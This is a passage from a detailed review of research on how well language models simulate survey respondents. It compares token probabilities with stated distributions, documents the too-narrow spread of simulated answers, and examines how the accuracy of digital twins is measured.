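| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic's Opus | Not tested | Not tested | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Giving every option the same probability, which requires no knowledge, gives a distance of 0.363. All three models that could be compared on token probabilities did worse than this, while all four did better when measured by the distributions they stated. A researcher who used only token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 had no information about public opinion.

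Raising the temperature shrinks the differences between a model's answer probabilities without changing the order of the options. If a model gives yes a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, about 4.4 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, so GPT-4 had mostly ranked the options sensibly but exaggerated the differences between them. The adjustment hardly helped Llama, so exaggeration can't have been Llama's main problem.

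Meister and colleagues define the *knowledge-to-simulation gap* as the percentage by which a model's error grows when it writes a sequence of answers instead of stating the share of each answer. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Opus. This definition leaves out token probabilities, and including them would make GPT-4's gap 140%.

Part of the gap is due to chance. Thirty answers drawn at random from the true shares would still miss them by 0.115 on average. If this error is independent of the errors in the stated shares, the two combine to roughly √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.256. Chance would then account for a little over half of GPT-4's gap, but only a little over a quarter of Opus's.

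A flat guess is also not very hard to beat. People who estimated the groups' answers to the US polls and the book questions had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares. Meister and colleagues consider this a weak result for GPT-4, because people are bad at guessing what supporters of the other party think, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

### Can models draw at random?

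The gap suggests that models may be able to describe a distribution without being able to draw from it. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested how well 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could draw from 15 standard probability distributions. The prompt named the distribution and gave its parameters. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in one long response and another 1,000 in separate runs. Statistical tests then checked whether the numbers could plausibly have come from the right distribution. In one response, the median model passed the tests for 1 of the 15 distributions and the best model for 6. In separate runs, 10 of the 11 models passed for none.

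With 1,000 numbers, these tests reject even deviations that would hardly matter to a pollster, so the size of the errors is more informative. In the simplest case, the models had to simulate a variable that is 1 with 70% probability and 0 otherwise. When they wrote all the numbers in one response, their share of 1s was off by at most 16 percentage points, and for five models by no more than 4. When each number came from a separate run, seven models were off by about 30 points, as they would be if they answered 1 every time. The result for separate runs is more relevant to silicon samples, which are normally generated that way.

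The same thing happened when the models described people. Six models each described a person in a coat 1,000 times, in separate runs. The prompt specified that 49.5% of the people should be male and that their heights should have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o made 75% of the people male and Llama 4 Scout only 3%. The standard deviation of the heights ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm, a spread ratio of 0.56 at best. Since the prompt gave the correct distribution, ignorance of the population can't explain these errors.

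The usual remedy is to have the model state the probabilities and have an ordinary random number generator draw the answers. But drawing each answer separately loses the links between a person's answers, unless the model also bases each new set of probabilities on that person's earlier answers.

### Groups and individuals

Meister and colleagues asked about groups, whereas silicon samples usually consist of individuals. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight readouts for described individuals, using ten freely available models and 32 million simulated answers. The questions were about voting in the US in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025, and about social change in the US. To get a stated distribution, they had the model give percentages for one person at a time, then averaged these over everyone in a subgroup, such as women or the residents of one state.

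Stated percentages again worked better than token probabilities in most cases. For the German elections, they reduced the total variation distance from the real subgroup shares by about 0.22 in 2017 and 0.30 in 2025. For the US election, the reduction was only 0.03, which could be due to chance. Argyle and colleagues had used GPT-3's token probabilities for that election, among others, so their results conflict less with the later criticism of this method than they seem to.

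Ahnert and colleagues also put the options in reverse order and replaced their full text with letters, then measured how well the answers agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the larger models scored 0.27 with token probabilities, 0.60 with stated percentages, and 0.74 when they had to name one option in a fixed format. A percentage that changes when Trump moves from option A to option B is a poor measure of both the share of voters who chose Trump and the model's uncertainty about one voter.

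Having the model name one option also predicted individuals' answers best in three of the four surveys. But Ahnert and colleagues judged each stated distribution only by its most probable option, so the comparison doesn't show whether the percentages were calibrated.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models released as late as July 2026. Its data include answers to a 50-question personality test and decisions in economic games, such as how to divide money with another player. On nine tasks, it compared a model's stated shares with the shares the model produced when it predicted many individuals one by one. General-purpose models mostly did better with stated shares, and Claude Opus 5 did so on seven of the nine tasks. But this advantage depended on how much information the model had about each individual. The table gives Claude Opus 5's Wasserstein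 distances for the personality questions, which have a five-point scale. Even a new sample of people would differ from the original by about 0.26.

| What the model knew about each individual | Shares from individual predictions | Stated shares |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Answers to earlier questions | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Answers to the 49 other questions | 0.34 | 0.39 |

When the model had 49 of a person's answers to go on, predicting individuals gave more accurate shares than asking the model to state the shares directly. The same was true of 12 of the 13 general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested both ways. The variance formula may explain this, because best guesses vary only as much as the description explains, and 49 answers explain far more than age, race and gender. So the gap between stating shares and simulating individuals comes partly from descriptions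 that contain too little information, and better information can close it even if the model is no better at drawing answers at random.

Huang and colleagues also report that the usual pattern reverses for models trained on records of human behavior. Their main example is Centaur-70B, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. It ranked second when they pooled its individual predictions but last when it output the shares directly. With demographics alone, its distances were 0.43 for the pooled predictions and 0.78 for the direct shares. The pooled predictions gave better shares on all nine tasks. The reversal is less clear for the three other behavior-trained models tested both ways, whose pooled predictions gave better shares on only three to five tasks each.

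Centaur's result makes sense if its training used a proper scoring rule to reward forecasts of what each person did. A model can learn from such training what share of a group gives each answer, without learning to state those shares as percentages. Asking the model for percentages would then be the wrong way to find out what it has learned.

Centaur also preserved more of the variety in human answers than the leading general-purpose models did. Its average spread ratio across the nine tasks was 0.93, compared with 0.53 to 0.70 for those models. But it ranked 18th of 20 at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 5 ranked first. Some of this difference is expected because Huang and colleagues scored single answers, which favors best guesses over random draws. When they trained two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples of human behavior, scores improved by 46–63% for distributions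 and by 4–12% for individuals.

### Decision models

A decision model seems to offer what a silicon sample needs, since it returns a probability for every option at little cost. Duan and colleagues tested Jev on 10,938 questions with known answers, in fields ranging from law to common sense. Jev chose correctly 78.4% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 5 points on average. GPT-6 Luna, which wrote out its probabilities, was right slightly more often (80.9%) but had a gap of about 12 points. So on questions with known answers, Jev's probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right.

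The results were very different for questions with known probabilities. In each of 100 questions, a hidden label was A, B, C or D, with chances that could be calculated from simple counts. The most probable label had an average chance of 35.6%, but Jev gave it 89.4%. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, stated that label's chance with an average error of less than 3 percentage points, or 0.1 points if it reasoned first. As in the biased-coin test two years earlier, asking a model to state the odds worked much better than reading them from the probabilities it assigned to the options.

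Duan and colleagues conclude that Jev overstates probabilities. Its 89% is far too high if it means the chance that the hidden label is A, but too low if it means Jev's confidence that it has found the best option, because Jev picked the most probable label in all 100 cases. A user can't tell from good calibration on questions with one correct answer which meaning applies to a survey question.

Duan and colleagues' own decision model, SII-Decision-27B, isn't trained to predict population shares either. The original language model reasons through each training question twice, and the researchers average its final option probabilities. They then train it to give that average immediately, without the reasoning. Because the target includes no human answers, the percentages predict what the model would answer after reasoning, which may or may not resemble how people answer.

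Decision models predicted individuals' survey answers about as well as other models did. Given demographic profiles, the decision models Jev and SII-Decision-27B correctly predicted 37.7% and 39.9% of 277,500 answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly predicted 37.9% without reasoning and 40.4% with it. Jev took half a second per answer, and DeepSeek with reasoning took three and a half minutes. The test scored only each model's best guess and not its probabilities, which are the main reason to use a decision model.

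Duan and colleagues tested SII-Decision-27B on a whole population by simulating the 2024 US presidential election. The model played about 330,000 voters based on real social media users, and each voter chose between Harris and Trump twice, once with the names in each order. Each state's forecast was the average probability of a vote for Harris. The simulation got 47 of 51 results right (counting Washington, D.C.), one more than an earlier version in which GPT-4o mini wrote out every vote, but only two more than repeating the 2020 results would have got right. Its errors in the vote shares were about twice as large as in the earlier version.

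A simulation gets a state's winner right if its average probability falls on the correct side of 50%, but its estimate of the vote share depends on how high each voter's probability is. If the probabilities had been calibrated for a representative sample of voters, they would have averaged to the real shares. But every simulation overestimated Harris's share, by two to six points on average, and all four wrong results were in states that Trump won. Social media users may not be a representative sample, but that probably doesn't explain all of the error, because Jev also leaned toward Harris in a preliminary run that used only demographic profiles from a different pool of voters. In that run, liberal Republicans switched to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats switched to Trump.

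## How well do models reproduce the spread of a population's answers?

Simulated populations often come fairly close to a real population's average opinion, but their members disagree with one another far too little. Researchers noticed this in the first large comparisons, and the problem persists in those made with models from 2026. Asking a model to state the whole distribution of answers at once restores much of the missing variety, but sometimes adds too much.

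### The first large comparisons

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls. It compared nine models' token probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Each of the 60 groups resembled the public as a whole more closely than any of the models did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, even on contentious subjects such as guns. It would look like a good model of Democrats if only the most common answers were compared, but it did not reproduce the disagreement among real Democrats. Telling the models which group to imitate helped only modestly.

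*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. An Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians had chosen it. Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers but didn't make them much more varied. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, while about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer.

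These figures are weaker evidence against silicon sampling than they seem. Token probabilities can leave out much of what a model could report about a group if asked directly. And when the prompt names no population, the answers needn't match any particular one.

James Bisbee and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2024 by simulating respondents to the American National Election Studies. According to Ma and colleagues, every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but the simulated answers varied too little. One standard deviation is also a loose standard for an average, since it can allow an error of three points on a ten-point question that divides people.

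### Averages without the variety

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, repeated this kind of test with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. They gave the model 14 demographic details about each of the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. The model answered 27 questions as that person, 8 about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as theft or divorce can be justified. "Slow" sampling put one question or a small block of related questions in each request, while "fast" sampling put the whole questionnaire in a single request. The researchers ran each version 30 times per person.

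The simulated averages differed from the human ones by 0.40 standard deviations with slow sampling and 0.37 with fast sampling. The simulated spread was a much worse match. It was too small on all 27 questions, and the average ratio of simulated to human standard deviation was only 0.24 for slow sampling and 0.23 for fast. The variance ratios would be even smaller. The table shows some of the slow-sampling results for the ethical questions, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

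| Question | Human average | Simulated average | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 0.70 |

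On eight questions, including theft and benefits fraud, nearly all of the simulated Singaporeans gave the same answer. On euthanasia, the average simulated answer was nearly right, but the simulated people clustered around it while real people spread out across the scale. The simulated answers varied most on homosexuality, although their average was among the least accurate. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model reflects homosexuality's status as the one moral question on which Singapore is openly divided. But real people's answers were just as spread out on the death penalty and more so on euthanasia, so if the model does reflect public controversy, it fails to reproduce disagreement that is as wide but perhaps less visible.

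If each simulated answer were the guess that minimizes squared error given the person's profile, a ratio of 0.24 would imply that the profile explains about 6% of the variance in human answers, and demographic details may well explain no more than that. But such guesses would also have the same average as the human answers, and on divorce the simulated average is almost two points too high. On theft, the model's answers look more like the result of always predicting the most common option.

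The reported ratios may be somewhat too low. Whole-number answers that average 1.44, as the slow answers about fare evasion do, must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50, but the paper gives 0.38. The researchers most likely averaged each person's 30 simulated answers before measuring the spread, which removes the variation between runs. If so, a single simulated sample would vary more than the paper reports. This doesn't materially affect the eight uniform questions, where an average of exactly 1.00, or 2.00 on the immigration scale, allows no variation.

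Researchers who use simulated answers to plan a study will recruit too few people if the answers have too little spread. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a spread ratio of 0.24 would lead them to recruit about one-seventeenth of the people required.

Slow sampling had the same problem, so putting all the questions in one request, as fast sampling does, did not cause it. The two methods erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions. Fast sampling took about 50 hours of computing instead of 335 and cost half as much, so Lam and colleagues recommend it to anyone who uses silicon samples at all.

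Similar results come from other kinds of data. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models against seven social science datasets, four of which follow the same people over time. Their benchmark, SSDataBench, checks the distribution of each variable, the links between pairs of variables, the prediction of outcomes from several variables, the order of events in people's lives, and how that order relates to people's characteristics. The models, which were given little information about each person, tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. Training a model on data from the relevant field improved the results, though Xie and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

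They deliberately tested populations. The review *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) notes their argument that success at predicting individuals should not be the main test for data meant to describe a population. By that standard, compressing people into types is a serious failure, even if each type is a sensible guess about the people it replaces.

The loss of variety is easiest to see in questions that let people tick several options. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, put three such questions, two American and one German, to panels of 500 simulated people described by four demographic attributes. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option, no simulated person ticked the option. Some of these options were common among real people. About 22% of the American respondents had visited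 an emergency room, but two of five models produced panels in which nobody had. In Germany, 23% of people named immigration as an important issue, but in two of three simulated panels nobody did.

An average error can hide such gaps, because an option that 4% of people choose adds only 4 points of error if no simulated respondent picks it. Doudkin therefore recommends counting such unpicked options, which requires no human data. Minds AI Labs, the company behind the study, has a commercial interest in simulated panels, which makes the unfavorable result more credible.

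### Variety between people and randomness between runs

Simulated answers can vary from person to person, and from run to run for the same person. These two parts add up to the total variance, as they do for human answers. Adding randomness may therefore not be enough to fix a model whose answers are too uniform.

Either part can be large without the other. At temperature zero, a model gives each profile the same answer every time, but a simulated town's answers can still vary if the model always answers yes for parents and no for everyone else. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that, on average, only 2–3% of its 5,441 simulated respondents shared a demographic profile with another. Nearly all of the prompts were therefore different, so even a model with no randomness could have produced a varied population. A model that answers yes or no at random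 for every resident, with equal probability, also produces varied answers, but they don't depend on who the residents are.

Randomness between runs can stand in for what a profile leaves out about a person, but only if the model has the right probabilities for each profile. Raising the temperature doesn't correct wrong probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 99% for every resident, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 lowers this only to 97%. A much higher temperature would create disagreement, but on every question, including those on which people agree.

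Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, tested this with survey data from Turkey. The simulated answers had a spread ratio of about 0.5 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. Özkan attributes this to a lack of variety between simulated people, since temperature only adds randomness within a single call.

### Asking once for the whole distribution

Özkan's main experiment compared two ways to simulate how Turks would react to a situation with several possible responses. In the first, an open model from the Qwen family played individual people and chose one response for each. The people it played came from the 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. Their descriptions included demographics and actual answers about values, so they were much more detailed than the usual demographic profile. In the second, the model received a single request for the percentage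 of the population that would choose each response. Researchers call this *verbalized sampling*, and its output is a stated distribution.

Each of the 20 comparisons (four situations, each run five times) pooled the choices of 40 characters drawn from the 2,414. On average, the most popular response got 69% of the characters' choices but only 36% of the stated distribution. The stated distributions were about as varied as an even split among 4.3 responses, while the pooled choices were only as varied as an even split among 2.2. Özkan counted a comparison as a "collapse" if the characters' most popular response had a share more than 15 percentage points above the largest share in the stated distribution, which happened in 85% of comparisons. Chance can't explain this, because a sample of 40 would rarely miss a true share of 36% by that much. A second model, GLM-5.2, gave similar results.

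Özkan got the 85% by comparing one output of the model with another. Nobody asked real Turks about these situations, so the figure does not measure how far the model departs from human behavior. The experiment shows that the model gives inconsistent answers when asked about a population in two ways, but it does not show that the more varied answer is the true one.

In a further test with 16 situations, characters agreed most when one response was the obviously sensible one. Clearer differences remained between groups of characters when the choice depended on a person's budget or values. Questions of taste could also produce strong agreement. On one about food, 96% of the characters' choices went to the same option.

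Özkan then compared answers with the real survey, using three models from different families. Individual simulation gave spread ratios of 0.40 to 0.56, meaning that the simulated population agreed too much. Asking for the whole distribution reduced the total variation distance from the human answers by 0.07 to 0.10, but raised the spread ratio to between 1.26 and 1.37, so the simulated population now disagreed too much. All three models overshot, which suggests the method itself is responsible. Models may distribute their percentages too evenly when they have to give a figure for every option.

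Adjusting the percentages can partly correct the overshoot. Sharpening them brought the spread closer to the human level but shifted the average answer, which lowered accuracy by four points on Özkan's 100-point scale. An adjustment that held the average fixed lowered the spread ratio to 1.11 and raised accuracy by about two points. Without human answers to a new question, though, a user can't tell whether the model's stated distribution is too wide. Giving the model a longer life story to play made the match worse, with spread ratios of 0.20 to 0.37, well below the human level.

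Doudkin's comparisons with human data support the general approach. When a model estimated in one request what percentage of the population would tick each option, its average error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for panels of simulated people who each ticked options. The single request did better in all nine comparisons. Asking each simulated person for probabilities instead of ticks worked about as well as the single request, with an average error of 5.3 points after Doudkin adjusted the answers to one question that allowed only two ticks. The panels' large errors therefore came mainly from making each simulated person choose definite answers.

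Özkan proposes getting the distribution from one request, then assigning each character an answer so that the totals match the distribution and the individual answers fit the characters' profiles. This takes one request regardless of the number of characters, but any error in the stated distribution carries over to the simulated population.

A booking task suggests that even accurate survey answers may not carry over to behavior. GLM-5.2 played 60 of the Turkish characters booking a flight from Istanbul to Berlin. It chose the cheapest option 80% of the time. It chose comfort in none of the 2 low-income cases, 7% of the 27 middle-income cases and 32% of the 31 high-income cases. The rise with income is plausible, but the task covers one model and one kind of purchase, and without real bookings for comparison, we can't tell whether 80% is too high.

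In a related test, Özkan expected characters to buy a meal more often on a long flight than on a short one. With money held constant, long flights raised meal purchases by 10 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. An earlier version of the test misleadingly showed no such difference for GLM-5.2, because the long flight cost ten times as much as the short one and used up most of the budget, which made declining the meal reasonable.

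### Where the shares are accurate, and why

Some of the favorable results hold up. GPT-3's simulated vote shares for 2012 were within two points of the human figures, and GPT-5.4 came close to the average Singaporean view of euthanasia. Centaur, which was trained on records of human behavior, kept much more of the variety in people's answers than general-purpose models did. On Chilean survey questions about trust, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) report that simulated answers matched human ones with an accuracy above 0.90. However, accuracy measures matches between individual answers, so when most people answer a question the same way, it can be high even if every simulated person gives that answer.

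Models seem to do best on familiar political questions. In earlier tests by the survey company Verasight, simulated samples came within about four points of the real percentages on frequently asked political questions, with larger errors for subgroups. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* summarizes a later test that used new questions, submitted by people in polling and market research in December 2025. Verasight put the questions to 2,000 American adults and had a model answer them from the same people's demographic traits. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) concludes that the simulated sample failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but because the questions were new, the model could not have read the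 answers beforehand.

Accuracy also differs between groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that all of their models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Lam and colleagues cite an earlier study in Singapore, which found that simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people than for others.

Most tests use published surveys, so a model may do well because its training text contained the results. Özkan's clearest example is a past Turkish election. Özkan left party preference out of the data and asked the model for the distribution of votes. Its stated shares had a total variation distance of 0.051 from the official result, compared with 0.095 for the survey respondents' own reports. A model inferring votes from respondents' values would be unlikely to beat those reports, so Özkan concludes that it had memorized the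 result. Memorization apparently did not help when the model voted as one character at a time. It then gave the largest party 88% of the vote, compared with a true share of 42.6%.

Three further tests examined whether the Qwen model could reason beyond recall. In the first, estimates tailored to subgroups were less accurate than the national figures. In the second, the model got the direction of differences between subgroups right only 62% of the time. In the third, Özkan changed a detail in the prompt that should have affected opinions, and the average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. Changing an irrelevant detail moved it by 1.49 points, so the first shift doesn't show that the model understood the relevant detail.

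Recall doesn't explain everything, though. Descriptions built from five of a person's values predicted ten other attitudes better than demographics alone, by about three points on the accuracy scale. Models also reproduced shifts in American attitudes toward marijuana and homosexuality between 2016 and 2022, but not in trust. These surveys were already public, so only a test on opinions collected after a model was trained could show how much of this is recall.

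Doudkin addressed the same problem by calculating unpublished survey results for three narrow demographic groups. The better of the two panel methods was off by 7.7 points on average, and asking directly for the percentages was off by 7.5. Using the published national figures for every group would have been off by only 7.0. In a larger exploratory test with 30 groups, the simulated answers followed the real differences between groups fairly well, but the estimates for most options were consistently too high or too low. Correcting this bias with real data from a few groups made the estimates more accurate than the national figures.

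A model can also do well by associating a typical opinion with a country's name. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used two small open models to simulate respondents from 30 European countries on 42 questions. When the profiles included only age, sex and birth year, the simulated country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (median −0.03 across questions). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, and adding more personal details did not consistently improve the results. Averaging the real results of neighboring countries, without any language model, ranked the countries about as well and estimated their averages more accurately.

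The models' ranking of countries also depended on how the prompt described the answer scale. When the prompt gave only numbers, the models reversed the ranking on some questions, and labeling the ends of the scale in words fixed this. A model can therefore capture roughly how countries differ but still report them in reverse order. Wang accepts silicon samples for exploratory comparisons between countries if researchers first check each question against human data, but not for conclusions about how opinions are distributed within a country.

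## How well do models predict a particular person's answers?

Researchers test predictions about individuals against those people's answers to the same questions. Most such tests use digital twins built from a person's interview or earlier answers. Twins predict well when they are given the person's answers to similar questions. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, they do little better than a model given only the person's demographics. The best-known results come from scoring a single predicted answer per question, so they don't show whether a model's probabilities are calibrated.

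### Two-hour interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script from an earlier research project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered life stories, work, money, health and politics. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

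The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5. For each person, the model received basic demographics, a short self-description, the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both the transcript and the survey answers. The researchers always withheld the answers the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated interview questions, which left 150.

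| Prediction of GSS answers | Accuracy | Divided by human consistency | Share of the way from the most common answer to human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.44 | Below 0 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

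Demographics barely helped here, even though they included party and ideology. Adding the interview improved predictions by nine points. Survey answers alone did equally well (69.3%), and the interview and survey answers together added more than twelve points.

In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Randomly removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%, so much of it was redundant.

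Three of the researchers later founded Simile, the company that sells "agentic twins" of consumers, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Dividing by human consistency

People don't always answer a question the same way twice. When Park and colleagues' participants answered the GSS again two weeks later, they repeated their answers 79.5% of the time, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match 100% of them. The researchers therefore defined *normalized accuracy*, which divides a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A value of 1 means the model predicts a person's answers as well as the person reproduces them.

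The first version of the paper reported a normalized accuracy of 85% for simulations based on interviews, and this became one of the best-known figures in the field. The current version gives 0.88 for interviews and 0.92 for interviews combined with survey answers. (The table's ratios of averages can be slightly lower, probably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each person first.)

The main objection is that a high score requires little knowledge of the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a normalized accuracy of 0.75, and random guessing gives 0.44. The last column of the table uses a stricter scale, on which predicting the most common answer scores zero. On that scale, predictions based on the interview get halfway to human consistency, and predictions based on both the interview and survey answers get two-thirds of the way. The predictions therefore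 still contain a lot of information about individuals, though less than "92%" suggests.

A forecaster's accuracy can also exceed human consistency, so consistency is not a true upper limit. Imagine again the town where each resident says yes to the swimming pool with probability 60% whenever someone asks. Two answers from the same resident agree only 52% of the time, but a forecaster who always guesses yes is right 60% of the time. This is because a person's second answer resembles a random draw, which is right less often than a best guess. The forecaster's normalized accuracy is 0.60 / 0.52 = 1.15, although the forecaster can't tell any two residents apart.

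Models' answers are more like a best guess at what a person would say than a second interview with them. When Park and colleagues ran the combined simulation twice for 200 participants, it gave the same GSS answer 95% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. So even if a model's normalized accuracy is near 1, there may still be more to learn about the person.

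Some of the measured accuracy also depended on when people answered. The combined simulation was right 72.8% of the time when compared with people's first answers, and 70.7% when compared with their answers two weeks later. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points for simulations based on survey answers alone and by 0.9 points for those based on interviews.

### Digital twins and new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins. Over four sessions, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their personality, knowledge, preferences and decisions. GPT-4.1 mini received most of each person's answers and predicted the rest, which came mainly from classic experiments on how people make decisions.

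The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, with partial credit for near misses on rating scales. The participants' own consistency was 81.7%, and Toubia and colleagues report the ratio of the two as 87.67%. But with partial credit, random guesses score 59.2%, which is 72% of the participants' consistency. The twins therefore covered a little over half of the distance from random guessing to human consistency.

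Many of the twins' errors were answers that were more accurate or more sensible than people's. One experiment tests whether people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen, by asking how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The twins didn't show this effect because 98.8% of them gave the correct number, 54. Another question described a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins.

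Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with a model that knew only demographics, but several of them did in a follow-up, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a news article or approve of hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each person's twin, usually with access to more than 500 of that person's earlier answers.

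| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

More than 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people. (The model that knew nothing has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

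Correlations stayed low when Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the twin data. The highest, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero.

The twins' averages were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

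### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Accuracy measures how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while correlation measures whether people with higher predictions gave higher answers. If most people choose 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, a model that predicts 5 for everyone is usually close, but its predictions can't be used to tell who chose 6.

A model can also get better at ranking people without its predictions getting closer to their answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a twin with more information predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twin puts the two people in the right order. In the real answers to this question, the extra information raised the correlation from 0.11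 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A weak correlation between predicted and actual answers barely improves accuracy. If answers follow a bell curve and the predictions make the best use of their information, the typical error with a correlation of r is √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone. With r = 0.2, the error falls by 2%, so if predicting the average gave an accuracy of 0.740, the better predictions would reach 0.745. Even a correlation of 0.5 would raise accuracy to only about 0.775. A model can therefore have an accuracy near 0.75 with almost no information about individuals.

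By the same reasoning, best guesses should vary less than real answers. At a correlation of 0.2, ideal predictions would have only a fifth of the standard deviation of people's answers. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, but it is also what we would expect from best guesses.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own. They conclude that the twins' answers stay too close to the underlying model's. But good predictions would show much the same pattern when a profile explains less than half of the variance, because the best predictions are then closer to the population's average than to people's actual answers. The twins' wrong averages are better evidence of a fault, since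 predictions that made the best use of the available information would get the averages right.

What a correlation shows also depends on what it compares. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the personality scores of real people and those of simulations based on demographics. They calculated a correlation across five traits for each person, then averaged these correlations. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model that reproduces this typical pattern gets a high correlation for almost everyone. The same simulations had an average error of 0.65 points, exactly what predicting the average for everyone would give.

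The difference is even larger in the economic games. The combined simulation's choices had a correlation of 0.45 with the real ones across the five games within each person. The correlation across people within each game was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart. A company that wants to know which customers will buy a product needs a high correlation across people.

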